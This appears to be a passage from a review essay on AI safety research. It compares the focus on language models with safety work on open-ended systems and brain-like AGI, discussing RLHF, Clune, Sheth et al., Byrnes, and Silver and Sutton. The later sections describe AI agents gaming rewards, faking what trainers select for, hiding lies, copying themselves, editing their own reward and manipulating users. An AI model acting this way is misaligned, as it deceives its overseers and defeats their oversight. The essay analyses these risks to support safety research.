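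There is less evidence that researchers chose language models because the results are easy to publish. A commenter on Ngo's post thinks that small grants and training programs pushed newcomers to AI control into running experiments within days, when they should have spent weeks reading. That would favor systems that anyone can start testing immediately. But convenience also shaped the field before language models. Leike and colleagues left out several problems, including scalable oversight and reward learning, because those problems were harder to turn into gridworlds.

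Some researchers gave a safety reason for the move. Ngo remembers people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's reinforcement-learning agents. He doubts they meant it, because alignment researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models. Marks still thinks the basic argument is right, but it is mainly a reason to *build* language models. If self-directed agents are more dangerous and somebody may build them anyway, they need more safety research.

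### Did alignment work become capability work?

Ngo mainly objects that alignment research stopped being distinct from research that simply makes AI more capable. He blames a culture he calls "pragmatic alignment", whose members, he writes, could justify almost any project by its expected consequences and rarely accused each other of rationalizing. Amodei, for example, pushed to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly on the grounds that better models would help alignment research. Ngo thinks a farsighted person whose only aim was more powerful AI would have written papers much like the RLHF papers.

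Ngo nevertheless concedes that Christiano's forecast has held up so far, because AGI is much closer and nobody has had to discover anything fundamentally new about intelligence to get this far. He objects to the research strategy, arguing that Christiano treated a deep understanding of intelligence as an alternative to prosaic AI and so overlooked the possibility of using that understanding to align neural networks that other people build without it.

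Christiano published his defense of RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to train it on human feedback, perhaps with other AI systems helping people judge its actions. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this would be impractically expensive, so they had little interest in subtler problems, such as what happens when a system learns to mislead its judges. He argued that showing the basic method worked made those problems worth studying and gave researchers the tools for more ambitious methods such as debate. He did not think every improvement to RLHF counted as alignment research.

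Christiano argued that others would have developed RLHF anyway, and guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect of RLHF was much larger, because he saw it as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap had narrowed by the end of their exchange, when Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had sped up AI by one to four weeks and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. They still disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to RLHF, since Christiano believed that ordinary supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

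Ngo disputes this by citing InstructGPT's best-known result, that people preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. The larger model was the original GPT-3, which had had neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF. Ngo assumes it had already had supervised fine-tuning, but because it hadn't, the result can't show how much RLHF added. His point about who else would have done the work is stronger. The other people building similar chatbots in 2022, at DeepMind and Anthropic, were also mostly alignment researchers, and they could also reason that someone else would do it anyway.

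Marks accepts that alignment research has sped up the commercial use of AI. He considers this unavoidable, because a method that solves a deep problem will usually improve today's products too. He wants critics to also count the benefits, including that current models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't. Ngo answers that much of what has gone well was luck. *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, found that on about half of the benchmarks it tested, a model's score closely tracked its general capabilities. A high score on one of those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of progress on safety in particular.

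### What would justify the concentration

Capable models, good jobs and paying customers would have drawn researchers to language models whether or not these were the best systems to study. The size of the field is so only weak evidence that its members compared language models with open-ended learners and decided the latter could wait. Some surely did, but most had no need to. Mixed motives do not show that the concentration is a mistake, since research can be useful whatever led someone to do it.

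Justifying the focus on language models would take an argument more like Christiano's. It would have to show that systems built with known methods will probably become transformative first, that lessons from today's language models will apply to other systems, and that work on those other systems can safely wait. Developments since 2016 favor his forecast, though they don't settle what comes next. He expects the lessons to carry over because the systems share techniques, so his case is fairly strong for self-evolving agents with a language model at their core and much weaker for brain-like AGI.

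Christiano's statements support different conclusions about whether alignment research should wait for more advanced systems. In 2016 he argued that having the finished system would make alignment work only several times more efficient. By 2023 he expected the great majority of effective safety work to happen once people had systems much closer to posing a risk. Taken alone, the later view is a reason to put off work on fully open-ended systems, as long as researchers will have enough time once such systems appear. It gives little reason to put off work on self-evolving agents, which people already build with known methods. By the logic of prosaic alignment, researchers should be studying those agents now.

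## Why open-endedness researchers say their systems need separate safety work

Some of the first warnings about open-ended systems came from people trying to build them. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) urged machine-learning researchers to put much more effort into AI-generating algorithms, which would start simple and learn to produce general AI mostly on their own. He also wrote that this research was more dangerous than the usual kind, partly because the designer of such a system chooses its starting conditions and incentives but has little direct control over what it produces. Later papers develop this argument. It is a good argument for some separate safety work, though researchers have also drawn conclusions from it that don't follow.

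### A process that could run away

Clune contrasted two main routes to general AI. On the "manual" route, researchers discover the parts of intelligence one at a time, and someone eventually combines dozens or hundreds of them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn both the structure of the neural network and the learning algorithm, and generate its own training environments. Clune modeled this approach on biological evolution, which has produced general intelligence once.

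Generating environments was the least developed part. An early attempt, POET, generates obstacle courses for simulated walking robots. Once a robot does well enough on one course, POET copies the course with small changes and keeps the new version only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots. A copy of the robot that does best on the new course then trains on it. POET can only vary features such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so the courses it generates are not a safety concern.

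Clune worried most that building a much more general open-ended system would be, by definition, an attempt to start a runaway process. A given amount of computing power might achieve little until someone combined it with the right ingredients, and that person might not realize what had happened until afterward. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first, but he did not rule out a large jump that surprised everyone.

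He also thought the resulting AI was less likely to share human values. If researchers copied the competition that drove evolution, they might get an AI that was violent or deceptive because those traits helped it survive in its simulated world. They could create these conditions by accident, by setting up incentives without foreseeing what behavior would succeed. They might also do so knowingly, if ruthless competition turned out to be the fastest way to general AI or if enough people believed it was.

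Clune's remaining argument was that people understand a machine better when they have built it piece by piece. This is now little reason to fear open-ended systems more than language models, because nobody built language models that way either. Engineers design the network and its training, but most of the model's abilities come from the data, and researchers have to work out afterward how it works. Clune partly anticipated this when he noted that even the small networks of 2019 were hard to understand, and that larger ones might be so opaque that any extra opacity would not matter.

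The argument about values is stronger. A language model learns from human writing, then from examples and rewards that people chose to shape its behavior. An AI that evolved in a simulated world might have had neither. Clune did suggest letting the environment generator draw on the internet, partly because the resulting AI might then understand people better.

Clune gave several reasons for publishing anyway. He argued that new technology usually does more good than harm, though he admitted that this one could be an exception. He also thought society can prepare better for a risk it knows about. And if this was the fastest route to general AI, he found it hard to imagine that nobody would take it. Christiano later argued likewise that others would have developed RLHF anyway. Clune accepted that people who build AI-generating algorithms therefore have a duty to stay in constant contact with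 safety researchers and ideally to do safety research themselves. He also asked whether it would be ethical to repeat evolution in a computer if the simulated creatures could suffer as animals have.

### What designers want and what agents want

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explained in more detail why designers have so little control. They distinguished three levels at which something can go wrong:

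- The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter really wants, which normally includes not hurting anyone.
- The *explicit incentive* is the pressure that the search or training process actually applies.
- The *agent incentive* is what an agent that comes out of the process pursues for itself.

Ordinary machine learning systems, too, can satisfy the explicit incentive while defeating the ideal objective, as when a cleaning robot disables its own vision so that it sees no mess. But the incentive in ordinary machine learning is at least a direct attempt to describe the goal. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier, for example, rewards accuracy.

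In open-ended search, the explicit incentive is often only a "speculative hypothesis" about what will lead to good results. An experimenter who wants intelligence might reward simulated organisms for surviving and reproducing, and hope that intelligence helps them do so. The incentive does not directly reward intelligence, let alone safety. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to someone who regulates an economy or awards research grants, and who can influence which kinds of things succeed without specifying any of them.

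Language models resemble open-ended learners in that their useful abilities are also by-products of training. They are first trained to predict internet text, which hardly anyone wants for its own sake, and they learn to write programs and answer questions in the process. Developers then use post-training to aim for the behavior they want. The safety of open-ended search may therefore depend a good deal on whether a similar corrective stage can follow it.

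Ecoffet and colleagues offer some evidence from biology that an agent produced by an open-ended process can be retrained afterward. People bred friendly, useful dogs from wolves, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals in only 30 generations, although evolution had not prepared either species to obey people. Attempts to intervene in a living ecology have often gone worse. "Killer bees" came from an effort to produce more honey, and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in to solve. These cases suggest that it is easier to retrain an agent taken out of an open-ended process than to steer the process while it runs. They are a limited guide to AI as capable as its trainers, because such an AI might work out what its trainers were selecting for and fake it, which a fox could not do.

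### Should agents outgrow their incentives?

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if it had been a project to create beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, but it produced people, whose own incentives include hunger and sexual desire. These drives helped our ancestors reproduce, but they are stand-ins for reproduction and can stop serving that purpose when conditions change. People use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

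Most alignment researchers would take this as a warning, because the agents ended up wanting something other than what the process selected for. Ecoffet and colleagues also see something good in it. Reason presumably evolved because it helped people survive, but people have since used it to question their own desires and to pursue justice, love and knowledge. A society that maximized reproduction would discard most of these pursuits as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans outgrew the incentive that produced them, so it may be desirable for artificial agents to outgrow theirs.

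This conflicts with much of alignment research, which tries to give an AI system the right objective and keep that objective from changing. In a standard thought experiment, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips understands that the goal is trivial but still turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The thought experiment rests on the orthogonality thesis, that an agent can be arbitrarily good at pursuing arbitrarily pointless goals. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the thesis has fairly strong philosophical support. They claim only that some agents can reconsider a bad goal, as humans to some degree have, not that a capable AI would do so automatically.

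The example is flawed because we judge the outcome by our own values. We approve of having escaped evolution's incentive because we are the ones who escaped. If evolution had been an engineer who wanted as many descendants as possible, birth control would have been a failure of alignment. Artificial agents that outgrew their incentives in the same way might be just as pleased, and people might be in the engineer's position. Evolution also left humans with the cruelty and deceit that Clune worried about.

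An agent that outgrows an incentive helps the designer only if it moves toward the ideal objective. Ecoffet and colleagues mention one reason it might. If moral realism is true, so that some ethical claims are objectively correct, capable agents might reason their way to the same moral conclusions as people. They point out that philosophers dispute this, and relying on it would be risky. Their argument also affects testing. In ordinary alignment work, an agent's departure from its training objective is a fault. If the objective was only a guess, testers would have to decide whether each departure was a fault or an improvement, and they have no established method for doing so.

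Ecoffet and colleagues describe the wider dilemma with two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they may study and share, and progress suffers. Ecoffet and colleagues don't choose between the two, and they offer "few confident recommendations" overall.

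Its suggestions for research are more concrete. One is to run an open-ended system for a while, copy it several times, and let the copies continue with different random numbers to see how far they diverge. If the results were similar, designers could at least predict roughly what to expect. Another is to train a controller that takes an exactly specified goal and chooses the explicit incentives most likely to achieve it. A proposed benchmark would measure how many new robot behaviors a search can find without ever trying one that crashes the robot into a wall. The paper also proposes tools that automatically interpret unfamiliar network designs, since open-ended search might invent entirely new kinds. Most of these studies would be cheap and harmless, and they would test the claim that open-ended systems are hard to control, which the paper leaves open.

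### Letting a language model choose what is interesting

Open-endedness researchers have since begun to steer their systems with language models, which makes the explicit incentive much less speculative. An agent that looks for tasks it can learn will find endless trivial ones, such as rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. To address this old problem, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to predict which tasks a person would find interesting, given what the agent can already do, and makes boring tasks a thousand times less likely to come up.

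In a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 repetitive ones (such as collecting two pieces of wood instead of one) and 1,023 that they treated as impossible. An agent that trained on tasks at random learned 4. One that concentrated on tasks where its success rate was changing learned 55, including 9 of the interesting ones. OMNI's agent learned 82, including 14 of the interesting ones.

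The paper says little about safety. Its first sentence makes the benefits of more powerful AI conditional on solving "the real, significant challenges of AI safety and existential risk", but the experiments do not address those challenges. Zhang and colleagues do warn that their own method is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They expect any model of what is interesting to show faults once a system optimizes against it. For example, a program trained to invent tasks that the model rates as interesting might eventually find tasks that the model rates highly but people do not find interesting. They propose to keep correcting the model with human feedback, much as in RLHF.

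An open-ended system can't use all of RLHF, however. RLHF also limits this kind of exploitation by penalizing a model for drifting too far from its starting point, but drifting far is the purpose of open-ended learning. A penalty strong enough to offer much protection would stop the system from discovering much. A well-tested alignment method would therefore need to be replaced or at least thoroughly redesigned. The problem would become more serious if developers used a language model to screen out dangerous tasks as well as boring ones, because the search might then find dangerous tasks that the model failed to recognize.

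Hughes and colleagues, who think that any superhuman AI will have to be open-ended, also expect language models to guide the search toward things people care about. They argue that researchers should work on safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the right safety measures may depend on how the system works. They treat safety as part of the minimum specification for a system worth building, and discuss five kinds of risk:

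- The system may create something dangerous or act dangerously itself, especially if it explores and keeps learning in the real world.
- People may no longer understand what it produces.
- They may understand it and still be unable to direct it, since it has no clear objective to adjust and is unpredictable by design.
- Society may not adapt fast enough to what it produces.
- Systems that are safe separately may cause trouble together.

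The researchers define a system as open-ended for human observers only while people can learn from what it produces, so safety and open-endedness both seem to require human understanding. A system that nobody could learn from would no longer meet this definition, but it could keep running and might still be useful. A company could sell a drug that worked even if nobody could follow how the system had found it, and would then have less reason to pay for an explanation.

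The overlap is more convincing for directing a system. A program that explored all of mathematics could produce mostly obscure theorems, and one that explored proteins could produce mostly useless proteins. Developers would want to steer such systems for commercial reasons, and the same controls might keep them away from dangerous results. Hughes and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended. They also expect some failures to be unforeseeable, so they want safety measures that get stronger as new problems appear.

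### When a safety test goes out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) make the most complete case for separate safety work in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML accepted a revised version as a position paper under the stronger title *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. In its abstract, Sheth and colleagues argue that the safety problems of open-ended AI "differ qualitatively" from those of static or task-bounded models, and that existing safety frameworks are unlikely to solve these problems on their own.

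The 2025 version groups the difficulties under seven headings: unpredictability, the conflict between creativity and control, misalignment, tracing the causes of an outcome, the cost of running and checking the system, trade-offs between competing aims, and effects on society. The revised version also compares the field with general AI safety. These are some of the main contrasts, in simplified form:

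| | General AI safety | Safety of open-ended AI |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fixed or stated in advance | Emerges from the process |
| What to align | A model's behavior | A process that keeps changing |
| New situations | Usually limited | The system creates them without limit |
| Testing | Once or at intervals | Continuous |
| Tracing causes | Often possible to reproduce a result | Difficult to reproduce a result |
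| Response to failure | Go back to an earlier version or retrain | Intervene early and stop the run |

The contrast in testing is the easiest to make precise. Let $R(X_t)$ be the risk from the artifact that the system produces at time $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest risk that its overseers will accept. Certification fails when

$$R(X_t) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad R(X_{t'}) > \varepsilon \ \text{ for some } t' > t.$$

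The overseers correctly judge one artifact to be safe, and a later one exceeds the limit.

Suppose a system designs a series of software agents, and overseers will accept a 5% chance that an agent causes a serious accident. They test agent 10, find a risk of 2% and approve the system. Each new agent is 5% riskier than the one before, so agent 11 has a risk of 2.1%. Each increase is small, but the risk reaches about 4.8% at agent 28 and just over 5% at agent 29. Overseers who tested every tenth agent would pass agent 20, at about 3.3%, and catch the problem at agent 30, after one agent had exceeded the limit. If the risk instead jumped from 2% to 8% between agents 10 and 11, they would miss nine unsafe agents before the next test. To stop every unsafe agent, they would have to test each agent before use.

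The example assumes that overseers can measure risk accurately, which is harder when each artifact is unlike anything they have tested before. It also assumes that the risk rises, but a system could invent board games forever without producing a dangerous one. The formula therefore describes how certification could fail but does not show that it will.

### What follows from novelty and learnability

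Sheth and colleagues derive the unpredictability of open-ended systems from the novelty condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Under that condition, some later artifact will always be harder to predict from what observers know now, so nobody can foresee at the start whether everything the system makes will be safe.

The derivation leaves out learnability, which guarantees that an observer who keeps watching will get better at predicting any given artifact. How much this helps depends on the system. Suppose the observer's loss (the error in predicting an artifact) is $T-t$ for artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. An observer who stopped watching would predict later artifacts less and less accurately, but one who kept watching would always have a loss of 1 on the next artifact. If the loss is $T-t/2$ instead, even the observer who keeps watching has a loss of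 $(T+1)/2$ on the next artifact, which grows without limit. Both systems are open-ended. Constant monitoring might be enough for the first system, but it would get steadily less reliable for the second.

Overseers can also know that an artifact is safe without predicting everything about it. Safety depends on whether they can predict the dangerous features of future artifacts, or whether the surroundings prevent those artifacts from doing damage. Go experts could not foresee AlphaGo's strategies, but everyone knew they would consist of legal moves on a Go board. A virus-design system has no such limit on the harm its products could do.

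Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are hard to align because their goals can change over time, they lack a fixed objective, and their parts may interact badly. For instance, agents that each prefer not to cause harm could end up in a competition where they cannot avoid it. The argument depends on these features because novelty and learnability, which define open-endedness, do not alone imply misalignment. Many open-ended systems probably have at least one of the features. Lacking a fixed objective is common among open-ended systems but not universal, since AlphaGo is open-ended by the same definition and had one fixed goal throughout.

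One opposing view that the 2025 paper lists is that open-ended systems are uncontrollable by nature, so safety measures are futile. The paper's definition of safety helps to answer this, because it requires only the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks, not a guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The paper also argues that fixed rules can prevent some failures even if they miss others. The tame foxes are further evidence against complete pessimism. If someone did show that a powerful open-ended system was uncontrollable, the sensible response would be not to run it, so the research that could show this is still worth doing.

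### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also propose an "impossible triangle" in which an open-ended system cannot be fast, highly novel and safe at the same time, so its developers must limit one of the three. They suggest that drug discovery should give up some speed and novelty, while games and art can give up some safety because less can go wrong. They don't prove that this trade-off exists, and their examples don't show it. If a system that makes music can do little harm, its developers can have speed and novelty while giving up almost no safety.

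The trade-off holds when people have to check every artifact and have limited time. If each artifact takes $h$ hours to check and reviewers have $C$ hours a week, the system can safely release at most $C/h$ artifacts a week. With 40 hours and one hour per artifact, that is 40. If the artifacts become so unfamiliar that each takes four hours, the limit falls to 10, unless the developers hire more reviewers or skip some checks. But the limit depends on review time, which better tools can reduce. For example, a computer can check a surprising mathematical proof about as easily as a routine one of the same length. Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend layers of oversight, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks every artifact and passes only the doubtful ones to a model that needs more compute or to a person. If that worked well, it would loosen the trade-off they call impossible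 to escape.

Another objection is that too much caution would hold the field back and take away the creativity that makes open-ended systems valuable. Researchers who call for separate safety work reply that rules exclude only part of the space a system can explore and leave it free to search the rest. This is reasonable when the dangerous part is small and easy to describe, but less reassuring when useful and dangerous discoveries lie close together, as in virus research. A rule strict enough to exclude the dangerous discoveries there would probably exclude much of the useful research too.

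### Language models also change after testing

Sheth and colleagues argue that developers should build safety in from the beginning and deal with the risks before large-scale deployment. Some critics would postpone safety work because they think today's open-ended systems are too weak to do much harm, and research on weak systems may teach little about strong ones. But inexpensive experiments like those Ecoffet and colleagues proposed don't require a dangerous system, and the case for waiting is weakest for problems that already affect language-model agents.

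Several of these problems also arise without open-ended learning. A model with fixed weights can meet requests that its testers never tried, and developers can give it new tools or instructions after the tests. For example, Claude 4's chat-based harmlessness training fell short once the models had tools. An agent with memory can change further as its notes accumulate. The 2025 version of Sheth and colleagues' paper classifies even continually adapting agents as "traditional" AI if they are not fully open-ended, yet such agents would have many of the difficulties in the table's right-hand column. The important distinction for testing is whether a system changes after it is tested, and many language-model agents already do.

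Tests still establish less about a system that changes itself than about a fixed model. If a fixed model passes 3,000 independent tests that resemble its future work, testers can be about 95% confident that it will fail less than once in 1,000 uses. New kinds of work weaken that conclusion, but testers can test the same model again on examples of the new work. When a system changes itself, the 3,000 results describe an earlier version, and testers need some reason to think the later one is similar. For a self-evolving agent they may have several: the underlying language model may be unchanged, they can read the agent's notes, and they can go back to an earlier copy. An AI-generating algorithm of the kind Clune proposed might offer none of these, because it could produce a new network with a new learning algorithm that nobody had studied.

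## The argument that powerful AI will come from a different learning algorithm

An AI-generating algorithm like Clune's would search for a new learning algorithm automatically, but Steven Byrnes expects people to find one by working out how the brain learns. Byrnes works full-time on the safety of brain-like AGI and published two essays on the subject in June 2025. *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap in AI's abilities) argues that the discovery would lead to superintelligence very quickly. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that the resulting AI would be ruthless unless somebody first finds a way to prevent that.

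Byrnes worries about how an AI learns, while Clune and Sheth worry about open-ended search, which keeps producing new things. A brain-like AI in charge of a single company would concern Byrnes even if it soon stopped producing anything new, and he explicitly excludes evolutionary search from his definition of brain-like AGI. The two concerns overlap, because he expects such an AI to keep learning as it works.

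Byrnes also expects designers to have more direct control over an AI than evolution had over people. Evolution influenced what people do only through their drives, so a designer who copied it would be two steps away from the AI's behavior. Byrnes thinks programmers will write the drives directly, as a reward function, the code that scores what the agent does. This is one reason he is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on extinction risk from AI, who often uses the analogy with evolution.

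### From the cortex to superintelligence

Byrnes reserves the term AGI for AI that could, for example, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. He reasons that some algorithm can do this because people can. He thinks the key part of that algorithm is a fairly uniform learning algorithm in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers of cells each. He also thinks the brain's design must be fairly simple because the instructions for building it fit in the genome. Brains of that same design existed in prehistoric Africa and later produced farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works, and nobody has turned any of them into a program with comparable abilities. Byrnes concludes that an important learning algorithm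 has yet to be discovered.

The brain proves that such an algorithm is possible. It is less clear that the algorithm is simple, since the human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, enough for a very complicated program. The brain's existence also doesn't show that it learns much better than today's AI. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while teaching an AI to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers replied that the person starts with years of everyday experience, and that people have spent more than a century adapting roads and cars to human drivers.

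Byrnes doesn't defend his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence in the first essay, but he gives part of his reasoning in the second. To get far beyond what anyone knows, an AI has to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. In mid-2025, language models could build on new ideas only within the text they were working on, or when developers trained them again. This is a good reason to doubt that a model with fixed weights will reach superintelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt that a self-evolving agent with a language model at its core will.

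Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could train one from scratch with a thousandth of the computation used for the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so this would be about $2 \times 10^{22}$. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second each, would need about 23 days at full efficiency, which is close to the couple of weeks he expects. He bases the estimate on his own views about which computations the brain performs. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew how, and governments that monitored only giant data centers would miss most of them.

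Byrnes estimates that once a brain-like AI first looks impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0–30 person-years of further research. By his account, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. He argues that the gap is larger for language models because they quickly become useful by imitating human writing, then have trouble getting beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go by playing against itself. By the time it could do anything useful, it would already have overcome most of the obstacles to superintelligence. Its developers could then make it larger and faster, or run many copies.

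Byrnes concludes that this last stretch would take at most about two years and might happen within a single training run. In two years, fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work, while the 1–5 full-time equivalents that Arb Research counts in brain-like AGI safety would do 2–10. The safety researchers might not know that this stretch had begun. Byrnes thinks the developers would have little reason to release an early version, because the research would cost little and a bit more work would greatly improve the system. He also doubts that the new AI could help with safety in time, because once it was good enough to contribute to alignment research, building a superintelligence would be much easier for it. He therefore wants the safety work done while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant.

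### Would it happen so suddenly?

One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but he points to simple ideas that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also argues that a problem can resist a great deal of effort and still have an elegant solution, citing the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody has proved despite a $1 million prize.

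Another objection to Byrnes's argument is that language models will discover the new algorithm themselves as AI gradually takes over AI research. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to remain helpful tools, like search engines and programming software. That is harder to believe now that language models have produced new mathematics, such as a result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. In the comments on *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that mathematicians can quickly understand such results with concepts they already have, so the models are not yet building a new body of knowledge. He also answers that the danger he cares about begins after the discovery, whether people or AI make it, and that most alignment researchers already study the period before it. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the possibility that AI able to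 find the algorithm could also speed up research on making it safe.

Byrnes also disagrees with critics who think language models will reach superintelligence before any rival is ready. He said in 2025 that everyone would find out "quite soon", and he supports planning for the possibility that he is wrong. Some people object that a new algorithm would be just another kind of machine learning. Byrnes agrees that it would be machine learning, but says the category is very broad. Even LSTMs and transformers, two types of network for predicting text, improve at different rates as they get more computing power. The more the algorithm behind the next kind of AI differs from that of language models, the less we can infer from them about its cost or safety.

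A long comment on the first essay raises a more serious problem for his timetable. The commenter argues that before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will probably have a much less efficient version that needs a huge cluster. Developers could make this version useful earlier by combining it with a language model or training it to imitate people, even if brains don't learn that way. The commenter also doubts that a simple algorithm implies a short research project. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers took many years to develop them. By the commenter's rough estimate, even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled play to far beyond the best human.

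In the essay, Byrnes asked what could hold a system back for hundreds of person-years after it became impressive but before it became superintelligent. The commenter answered that inefficiency could, since an early version might need a thousand times more computation than a brain. In July 2026 Byrnes added a note replying to a similar argument from the history of language models, which have become steadily more efficient over many years. He wrote that, to the extent that this is true, it is because language models rely so heavily on data and computing power, and brain-like AGI would not.

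Nobody can settle this without knowing the algorithm, so 0–30 person-years is best treated as a guess. The claim that safety research would have no time to catch up depends on that guess. If the true figure were 3,000, a company with 1,000 researchers would need three years, and safety researchers could study the increasingly capable systems it built during that time.

### Why it might be harder to align

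Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be a kind of reinforcement learner with three main parts. One predicts the result of an action, another (the critic) estimates how good that result would be, and the third chooses what to do. The closest existing system he names is MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari games.

Byrnes thinks the source of an AI's abilities largely determines how it treats people. In his view, a language model does well mainly because it writes what a person would write in the same situation. Human kindness is not usually a cover for something sinister, so a model that imitates people will mostly be sincere too. To show how much pretraining contributes, Byrnes uses a made-up example of a model asked for a difficult proof. It succeeds with probability $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable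 problems. Counted in doublings of the success rate, pretraining supplies 156 out of 164, or 95%. Byrnes puts the real share for language models at 99%. But the last few doublings turn a model that almost always fails into a useful one, so this count may understate their importance.

A brain-like AI would learn a lot from watching people without coming to share their motives. Suppose it sees a man queue up and leave with ice cream. It learns how to get ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it wants some. Most people would also feel some pull to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. An AI would have no such drives unless its programmers wrote a reward function that produced them.

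Writing a reward function is hard because the reward depends on what the programmers can detect. They might intend to penalize lying, but the code can penalize only the lies it detects, so an agent could learn to avoid getting caught. RLHF has a similar weakness, but its reward only adjusts behavior that the model already learned from people, and a penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the adjustment small. A language model trained too hard against its reward model tends to write gibberish. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI trained too hard against its reward to pursue the wrong goal competently, because all its behavior would come from reward.

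Even a good reward function might not be enough. The agent makes plans using its critic, which learns to predict reward and can be wrong about unfamiliar situations. Normally the reward corrects the critic afterward, but that would be too late if the agent had already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding, but they act on their prediction that taking it would be bad.

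Continual learning also makes the agent harder to supervise. A common proposal is to have a weaker but trusted AI check a small sample of a stronger one's decisions. Byrnes argues that if the stronger AI has spent six months planning a new company, the checker can't judge even 0.1% of the decisions without learning most of what the stronger AI has learned. Language-model agents with a long memory could pose the same problem, so researchers could start working on it now.

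### Agents that learn from experience

Silver and Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, also expect a move away from imitation, but they are much more optimistic about it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI is using up the human data that can improve it, and that imitation alone probably can't take it far beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more with a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

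Silver and Sutton believe that current technology is already a sufficient foundation for this change, even if no one finds the brain's algorithm. They think the change may have begun with language models trained by reinforcement learning. The success of such training is therefore better evidence for their forecast than for Byrnes's.

They also want to change where rewards come from. A person who rates an agent's suggestions in advance will mark down a good idea that seems odd, so they would reward measured results instead, such as a student's exam scores or the strength of a new material. To let users steer the agent, a neural network would choose and combine these measurements. In a simplified version, the reward is

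$$r_w = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n,$$

where each $s_i$ is a measurement and each $w_i$ is the weight that the network gives it. The agent learns to maximize $r_w$, while the system adjusts the weights to make the user more satisfied. If someone asks to get fitter, the measurements might be steps, hours of sleep and resting heart rate. If the agent then makes the user walk until they are exhausted, the user complains and the weight on steps goes down.

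Silver and Sutton claim three safety benefits for this kind of agent:

- It can adapt when hardware breaks or society changes, and can notice when its behavior is upsetting people.
- Its reward function can change too, so people can correct a bad goal step by step before it does great harm.
- It has to wait for results in the physical world, such as drug trials, which may slow down AI's improvement of itself.

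"Welcome to the Era of Experience" acknowledges that people would have fewer chances to intervene in what experience-driven agents do, that the agents may be harder to interpret, and that alignment would not be guaranteed. The three safety benefits it claims are also limited. Noticing that someone is upset helps only if the agent has a reason to care. The physical world doesn't slow learning that happens entirely in software, as AlphaProof's 100 million proofs show. Gradual correction is the most useful of the three, and Byrnes directs most of his criticism at it.

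### The trouble with the reward

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience but thinks the reward proposal would fail. An agent rewarded for steps could strap the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. He argues that adjusting the weights doesn't help if a sufficiently capable agent would behave dangerously under every possible combination. Rewarding the user's satisfaction is no safer, because the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into reporting it.

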